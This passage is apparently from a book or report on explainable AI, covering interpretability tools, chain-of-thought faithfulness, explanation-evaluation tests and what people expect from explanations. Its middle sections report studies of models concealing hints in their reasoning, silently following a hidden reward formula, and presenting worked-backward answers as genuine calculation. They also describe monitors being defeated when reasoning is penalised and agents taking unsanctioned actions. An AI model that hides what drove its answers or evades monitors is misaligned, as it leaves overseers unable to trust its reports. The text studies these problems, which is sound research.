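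3. Remove the features and links that have little influence on the output. This usually leaves a tenth of the features and error terms, and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Change these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model, which completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group of features that promotes naming a capital. That group and the "Texas" features together promote "Austin". The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

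The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would be unlikely to respond this way.

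Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter and still capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model is also approximate. In tests on a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best version, without error terms, chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for tokens that are easier to predict. The graphs show information moving from one word to another, but not why the attention layers moved it.

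Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Are the features real?

Several results cast doubt on sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four found only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

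They also compared trained autoencoders with versions in which the feature directions or activation patterns were partly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists other negative findings. Only about 30% of features recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. Plain logistic regression detects known concepts better than probes built on the features, even when data are scarce or mislabelled. Prompting and simple differences of averages also steer a model's output better than the features do.

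Researchers who use sparse autoencoders value them mainly for discovery. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes finding features for distress, or for a model's awareness that it is being tested, in transcripts of worrying behaviour. Researchers can then look for these features in other transcripts. Logistic regression cannot make the initial discovery because it needs labelled examples of the concept.

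Anthropic acknowledges that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. One experiment averaged the activations over each whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder. A language model used as a judge chose the averaged features as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying a particular turn among ten, at 74% compared with 95% for ordinary features.

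The discovery argument addresses the comparison with logistic regression but not the one with random features. If partly random features receive almost equally convincing labels, a convincing label is weak evidence of what the model computes. The Texas experiment is better evidence because the researchers predicted a specific change in the original model and then observed it. But a successful edit shows only that a direction affects the output, and the direction may not be one of the model's own basic units.

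### Translating activations into sentences

Anthropic's researchers have also tried to explain activations without using features. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the output of earlier tools still has to be interpreted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

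In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a simple calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92".

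In another test, the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activation from the edited description, and used the difference to alter the model's processing. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random alteration.

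The descriptions also contain many false details, and further training did not make them less frequent. One described a text on Korean historical records as citing a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable, especially when they recurred over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input text against the text itself, but they have no equivalent check for claims about the model's internal reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then test them by other methods.

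### Asking the model

When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the explanation is also generated text and may not match the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. However, the attribution graph showed that the model had combined two paths, one that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit, 5. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it learns to do arithmetic separately.

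Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This can be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, but the same study found both faithful and unfaithful examples. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, its text described using a calculator that it did not have. If the user suggested a final answer, Haiku worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it, but its text presented the steps as an ordinary calculation.

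### Planting a hint

Graphs take too much work to use on thousands of cases, so researchers often test a model's stated reasoning with hints. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

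*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

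In a second procedure, Young searched for telltale phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table compares the two procedures for the five hints that added text to the question.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the judging model | Acknowledged, by the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
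| Hidden data label it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows how much depends on the definition. The second procedure accepted any matching mention of the professor, while the judging model assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. These criteria can give different results because a model can mention the opinion and then reach the professor's answer through an argument that looks independent.

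The higher rates in 2026 do not show that models have become more faithful. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, but his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition and the model may have changed. His method could also wrongly count a model as concealing the hint when it had switched to the hinted answer for another reason.

The final answers that users see are less informative than the reasoning. Using a rough keyword search, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the bank's model worked the same way, its reasoning might mention a note from the branch manager while the letter to the applicant mentioned only debt.

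To understand the newest commercial models, outsiders depend largely on what developers disclose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026. No company reported all five indicators that Davies and Bearman recommend, one of which is a set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but found its reasoning still legible and informative.

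### How this differs from a rule trace

MYCIN's explanations and a language model's chain of thought both read as a series of reasons, but MYCIN's came from a record of the rules it had applied. If a language model writes "the applicant has too much debt", that is not guaranteed to be why it refused the loan. It might have refused because of the debt, the manager's note or an unidentified pattern, and produced the same sentence in each case.

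A chain of thought can still be part of the model's calculation, because the model reads its earlier tokens, including any intermediate results, as it produces later ones. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. In earlier experiments on Claude models, the effect varied greatly between tasks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. This is compatible with Young's finding on size, because a model can follow every step it writes and still leave out the hint that led it to write them.

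Even when a model's written steps matter, they don't include the calculations that produce each token. The text covers less of the process as models do more work without writing it down, as GPT-6 Astra can.

### Is a partly faithful account still useful?

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that monitoring an AI system does not require a completely faithful chain of thought, because the chain can reveal misbehaviour even if it does not mirror the model's internal computation. Davies and Bearman cite a hacking incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes further training to make reasoning easier to monitor.

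Young warns that monitoring a model's reasoning gives a false sense of security if the model does not mention what influenced it. Davies and Bearman add that developers can make this worse by penalising certain content in the reasoning, since a model may learn to leave out the text that reveals a behaviour without changing the behaviour itself.

Li and colleagues show that faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor need separate evidence. In their security experiment, a jury of three language models judged another model's analysis of code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but gave the right overall label to only 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly detected when an authority's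 hint had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment did not show that the reasoning helped.

A partly faithful account is also more useful to a reader who has many cases. An admission of misconduct in a chain of thought is useful evidence, but the absence of one proves little. A company that reads a million transcripts can learn a great deal from admissions even if they appear in only half the relevant cases. Applicant A has one letter, usually without the reasoning behind it, and cannot tell from the letter alone whether debt caused the refusal.

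## How can an explanation be checked against the model?

Researchers test explanations indirectly, by changing the network, the input or the training data and checking whether the explanation responds as a faithful one should. They developed most of these tests for heat maps of images. The tests are indirect because researchers have no set of correct explanations to compare a method's output with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, researchers who already knew which inputs mattered to a network would not need a method to estimate them.

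### Randomising the weights

A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomized the weights of an image network in 17 stages, from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random.

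A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Looking at the maps was a poor way to spot these failures. Integrated gradients still showed a recognisable bird after several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's outline stays visible whatever the network computes. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures.

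*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never look alike. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation scored badly, yet they clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients at predicting what happened when parts of the image were replaced with a blurred copy. One reason for their low scores is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

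The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test. A failed test is therefore a reason to examine a method more closely, but not enough reason to reject it.

### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

Deletion tests check whether the inputs with the highest scores really affect the output. An early version, from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, removes regions of an image in order of relevance, then starts again and removes them in reverse order. The score is the average gap between the two series of outputs:

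gap = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(least relevant first, k steps) − f(most relevant first, k steps)]

L is the number of steps, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. A good map gives a large gap because the output falls quickly in one order and slowly in the other.

Two common variants are comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls when the selected inputs are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how far it falls when only those inputs remain. They can give conflicting results for a correct explanation. Suppose an explanation attributes the bank's refusal of Applicant B, who has a good income but no steady job, to high debt, and removed inputs are replaced with values from the only kind of applicant the bank approves. If only B's debt remains, the network still refuses, so high debt is sufficient for the decision. The network also refuses if only the debt is removed, because B has no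 steady job, so by comprehensiveness the debt made no difference.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike the network's training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the mismatch with the training data rather than from lost information.

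*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this objection in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained to handle inputs changed in that way. A bank that wanted to use deletion tests would first have to train its network on applications with missing entries.

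Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing its internal features instead of its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features with the effects of altering each one. With a linear classifier, the size of the SHAP and integrated gradients scores correlated at only 0.26 with the size of the effect, and their signs did not reliably predict its direction. The classifier's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

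### Retraining without them

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to address the problem of the strange images. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a network from scratch and measures its accuracy. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, training five networks for each setting.

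Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a heat map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

However, the retrained network differs from the one being explained. Suppose the bank's records contain two inputs that always match, and its network uses only the first. An explanation that credits the first is correct, but a new network trained without it would use the second and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant inputs have been removed.

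Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a more awkward problem, and the 2026 version of their paper, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, shows it clearly. They retrained networks to identify birds after removing either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy without random pixels | Accuracy without a random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
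| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice contains any information about the network, but the rectangle scores much better as an explanation in the test. Neighboring pixels carry similar information, so a solid block is harder to fill in than scattered gaps.

Blurring a heat map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring makes the highlighted areas more solid and cannot add information about the network. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may have come from the shape of the highlighted areas.

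### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also generate data so that they know in advance which inputs matter. Hooker and colleagues did this to check the deletion test. They generated cases with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until they had removed 75% of the inputs and only the informative ones were left.

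Attribution methods have done poorly on benchmarks with planted causes. In one, the label depends on a tetromino, a shape made of four squares, placed on a noisy background. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) recounts that current methods did not consistently highlight the shape, and that edge detectors sometimes did better. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) describes experiments by Riccardo Guidotti on models with known rules, in which explainers that build rules failed to find all the features in the true conditions as the number of features grew. Stefanowski cites this result as a warning against relying on high fidelity. The tests of sparse autoencoders on artificial data used the same approach.

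Some of the errors these benchmarks count are debatable. Suppose the bank's income figures include a bonus that everyone receives in December. The month of an application is unrelated to repayment, but a good network will use it to correct the income figure. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular attribution methods systematically give credit to suppressors, which misleads anyone who assumes a high score means the input is linked to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a method that gives suppressors less credit, and tests it on planted shapes and artificial lesions in MRI scans.

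But the network does use the month, so an explanation that gave the month a score of zero would be less faithful to the network, even though it would be more helpful to someone studying why people default. Planted causes are a fair test of faithfulness only when researchers have confirmed that the network relies on them and nothing else.

### Changing the input slightly

Many evaluations also require similar inputs to get similar explanations. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of methods for data recorded over time, calls this continuity. Researchers test it by varying the input slightly and comparing the explanations.

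Stability is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If the loan network accepts values between 0 and 1, an applicant with an income of 0.5, a job score of 0.49 and no debt gets a score of 1.49, and the gradient for income is 2. Raising the job score to 0.51 activates the hidden unit, which doubles the gradient for income to 4, although the network's score rises only to 1.53. The explanation is unstable because the network responds differently on either side of the point where the unit becomes active. A method could also be perfectly stable but useless if it gave every applicant the same explanation.

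Stability can also conflict with other aims. Hidde Fokkema and others proved that attributions that change smoothly with the input can fail to show people near the decision boundary how to get a better result, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument starts from the fact that equally accurate models can rely on different features. If income and savings rise and fall together, one trained network may rely more on income and another on savings. A single ranking for both networks must be wrong about one of them, unless it puts neither feature above the other.

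### Methods disagree, and so do the tests

Developers often run several explanation methods on one case and get different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. Some disagreement is harmless, since methods with different baselines or neighbourhoods measure different things. But a developer who sees two different rankings usually has little evidence for choosing between them.

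*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could be useful if the resulting networks are simpler to describe. But agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because methods that share an assumption can all make the same mistake.

Tests of faithfulness also disagree with each other, so they do not settle the matter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analysed eight of them in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They proved that any two of three common tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims, and each test is based on a different interpretation of that claim.

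Their main case is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the omitted factors would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

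Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but not Applicant B's. Changing only B's debt or only B's job doesn't change the decision, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for such interactions, but they argue that a refusal notice should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to show where the application fell short.

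### Explanations designed to mislead

The discussion so far assumes that the model's owner is honest. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a model that bases its decisions on a protected trait, such as race, while its LIME or SHAP explanations point to harmless features. An auditor who sees only the explanations could approve a discriminatory system.

This matters for lending because Congress intended refusal notices partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notices cannot do this if a lender can give an innocent reason for a decision based on a protected characteristic. Auditors therefore need access to the model and its real decisions to compare outcomes between groups and run tests they choose themselves.

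### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. The limit applies even when everyone is honest and the software works perfectly. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and linear if an input that acts separately from the others gets the score it would get alone.

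Two models might score an applicant on savings alone. The applicant has savings of 1, and the baseline is 0. In the first model, the score is always twice the savings. In the second, the score rises from 0 to 3 as savings reach 0.8, then falls by 5 for each further unit, reaching 2 at savings of 1. Both models give the applicant a score of 2 and the baseline a score of 0, so any complete method must give savings an attribution of 2 in both. But saving a little more would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

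The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline must include values further away. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any attribution value and any local behaviour, some model in the family has both. It follows that any test based only on the attribution satisfies

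specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly reporting that it is absent. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

These guarantees are for the worst model in the family, and explanations might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

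The theorem leaves a good deal possible. Attributions still correctly divide up the difference from a baseline, and they describe linear models exactly. Gradients reliably show the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, people can simply run the model on altered inputs. If its output cannot change faster than some rate L, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε with n random trials over a range δ is

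1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 50 trials give a 99.5% chance of detection, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one calculation, checking whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark took roughly 20,000 trials. The method is practical for a bank's model but would not extend to a whole photograph.

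### Why evaluation remains hard

Faithfulness is only one of the qualities people want. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers for *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and listed twelve:

- Six concern content: correctness, completeness, consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity, contrastivity (the explanation separates this outcome from others) and the complexity of the features it uses.
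- Three concern presentation: compactness, composition (format and organisation) and confidence (whether it reports uncertainty).
- Three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence with what the user already knows, and controllability.

One in three of the papers supported its method only with selected examples. The list makes such gaps visible, but it gives no method for weighing one quality against another, and some measurements are weak substitutes for the quality they are named after. *EXCODER*, for instance, assesses coherence by agreement between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes score methods on whether the attributions sum correctly, a test that complete methods pass automatically.

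Stefanowski adds that there are too few benchmark datasets with agreed explanations, and that an explanation can go out of date when the data and the model keep changing. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check, also at 44.1%, was comparison with expert knowledge. This is a poor test of faithfulness, because if the network has learned something odd, a faithful explanation will look odd to experts.

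### Checking a rule trace

A rule-based expert system avoids most of these difficulties because its trace lists the rules the program used, so nobody has to invent unrealistic applicants or choose a baseline to find them out. If somebody replaced the bank's rules with random ones, the trace would list the random rules.

Applicant B's trace mentions only the missing job. It could still fail a deletion test, because finding a job would not change the decision. But that test checks whether the missing job alone made the difference, which is a different question.

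A trace cannot show whether the rules are right, as the old digitalis program's mistaken dose reduction illustrates. A bank can check its debt rule against past defaults. If it uses a neural network, it must first find out what the network does with debt and then make the same check.

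## What do people expect from an explanation?

An explanation can match a model exactly and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from decades of research in psychology and philosophy on what people want from explanations, looking for lessons for AI. He focused on everyday explanations of particular events, such as one refused loan, and reported four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect the explainer to select one or two causes from many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also treat explaining as a conversation, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows.

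### Why this and not that?

"Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It is a poor answer if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would explain that too. Philosophers call the event being explained the fact and the alternative the foil. Peter Lipton argued that an explanation should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

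An explanation of why a program gave one answer instead of another can be much shorter than a complete explanation. If a program labels a picture as a beetle instead of a spider, it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs, even though many other animals do too. Chin-Parker and Cantelon found that people select features this way without prompting. They asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to their category. Those describing the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those explaining focused on features that distinguished the categories.

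Van Bouwel and Weber argued that some why-questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. They also distinguished several kinds of contrast. Applicant A, for example, might ask why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, or why it refused A but approved a neighbour with a similar income and job. High debt could be the answer to both questions. But A might also ask why the bank refused this year after approving the same application last year. If A's circumstances have not changed, no score for income, job or debt can explain the difference, because the cause is a change in the bank's model or threshold.

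A system therefore has to find out which foil the person has in mind, by asking or guessing. Miller suggests the normal case as a default. He also notes that most AI researchers who had considered contrastive questions did not give contrastive answers, which would describe only the difference between the actual case and the foil. When the foil is a different decision, a counterfactual explanation comes close to such an answer.

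### Selecting a cause

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work early. Participants imagined themselves as his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read about the unusual route were more likely to change the route, and those who read about the early departure were more likely to change the time. When participants took the side of the teenager's family instead, they more often changed something the teenager had done. Denis Hilton counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in this short story.

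Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people select abnormal conditions as explanations. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals are the better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour explanations that involve deliberate acts. In a later experiment on accidents caused by an icy road, participants most preferred the explanation that somebody had sprayed the road on purpose, followed by an accidental water spill and then a storm.

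Bertram Malle found that people usually explain intentional acts by giving the person's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires behind the act. They may also mention background factors, such as personality or culture, or whatever enabled the act to succeed. For unintentional behaviour, they give only causes. Miller thinks this scheme suits programs that plan towards goals. A rescue robot's explanation could cite its goal of delivering first aid, and a planner's constant preference for the cheapest option would be a background factor, like a personality trait.

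To select causes as people do, a system needs information about which inputs are unusual and which ones people control, and its model may not contain that information. If nearly all applicants have steady jobs and many have high debt, the unusual fact about Applicant B is the lack of a steady job. During a wave of layoffs, it might be the debt. The loan network would make the same calculation in both cases, but the selected explanation would change.

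### Causes and probabilities

Miller argues that statistics and probabilities are less effective explanations than causes, though he does not claim that truth and likelihood are unimportant. In his example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. A reason for the whole class's low marks would be better, and a reason for her own mark better still.

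People also choose explanations that are not the most probable. In an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, participants read about a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick, and they preferred one explanation, pregnancy, to a combination of three separate ones. They may have thought pregnancy more likely, so Tania Lombrozo ran a similar experiment in which some participants learned how common each disease was. Even when a combination of diseases was more likely than a single one, people tended to choose the single disease unless the difference was large. The preference weakened when she told them the probability of the combination directly, which suggests that it came partly from difficulty with the arithmetic.

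Loan applicants expect to be told what lowered their score, not how often the bank refuses people like them. An explanation that high debt lowered the score can be true, but the correlations in a trained network are not evidence that debt causes people to default.

### Explanation as conversation

Hilton described explanation as two steps, finding the cause and then filling a gap in someone's knowledge. The second step follows the ordinary rules of conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out as four maxims. Speakers should say only what they have grounds to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

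Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people fit their explanations to what the listener already knows. Their participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Each then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George's character, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. The participants adjusted their explanations to supply what they thought the listener was missing. Mueller and colleagues point out that explaining something people already understand may make them doubt that they understood it.

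Irrelevant details also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. Apparently, people had assumed that the facts were mentioned because they mattered. Customers who receive a letter from a bank listing thirty feature scores may likewise assume that every score matters.

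A system that followed these rules would keep track of what the user knows, avoid repeating itself and answer follow-up questions. Alison Cawsey's EDGE program did much of this in the early 1990s. It estimated the user's knowledge and expertise from the conversation and adjusted its explanations to match, although she tested it on only a few people. Miller complained that later researchers had largely neglected such dialogue. Language models have since made conversation easy to provide, but their fluent explanations may not accurately describe how a system reached its decision.

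### A letter to Applicant A

A typical feature-attribution report would tell Applicant A that the score was 2, the threshold was 3, and the contributions were 3 for income, 2 for the job and −3 for debt. A letter that follows all four findings might read:

> We would have approved your loan if your debt had been lower. Your income and job counted in your favour, but your debt brought your score below the level we require. You can tell us if you think our record of your debt is wrong, or ask us how we measure it.

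The letter compares the refusal with approval, which is probably the alternative A has in mind. It picks out the debt, explains how it affected the decision, and quotes no refusal rates. A already knows about the debt but not that it was decisive, so the letter concentrates on its decisive role and leaves room for questions. The letter also describes the network accurately, since the network gives A a score of 5 without the high debt.

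### "The inmates running the asylum"

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, accused researchers in the field, including themselves, of building explanations for their own use. They took the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who design for themselves. People who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what a newcomer will find clear.

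Miller and colleagues drew their evidence from a reading list of 23 papers that researchers had suggested for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They excluded one, a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the others to be on topic. According to their table, 11 of the 17 cited no suitable social-science research on explanation, four cited some, and another both cited such research and based its algorithm on it. They could not classify the remaining paper. Of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate, only four used data from studies of human behaviour.

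They called the survey "merely illustrative", and citations only roughly indicate whether research serves its users. For example, the paper that introduced LIME scored zero for social science, yet they praised it because Ribeiro and colleagues had run their own experiments to find out what people needed. The lack of human testing is a more serious criticism, and it still applied in 2026, when Moshkovitz and colleagues found few user studies.

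### Should AI explanations copy human ones?

Miller argues that people will expect AI systems to explain themselves as humans do, because people readily treat objects as if they had minds. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes' intentions and emotions. But a humanlike explanation may give a false picture of the machine. If a letter told A that the system "was worried about your debt", A might reasonably think that an appeal to special circumstances could change its mind, even though the loan network has no input for them.

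Listeners also consider a speaker's motives. Dodd and Bradshaw found that people trusted a bystander's account of a car accident more than the driver's. An applicant might see software as a bystander, even though the bank chose it and decided how it selects causes.

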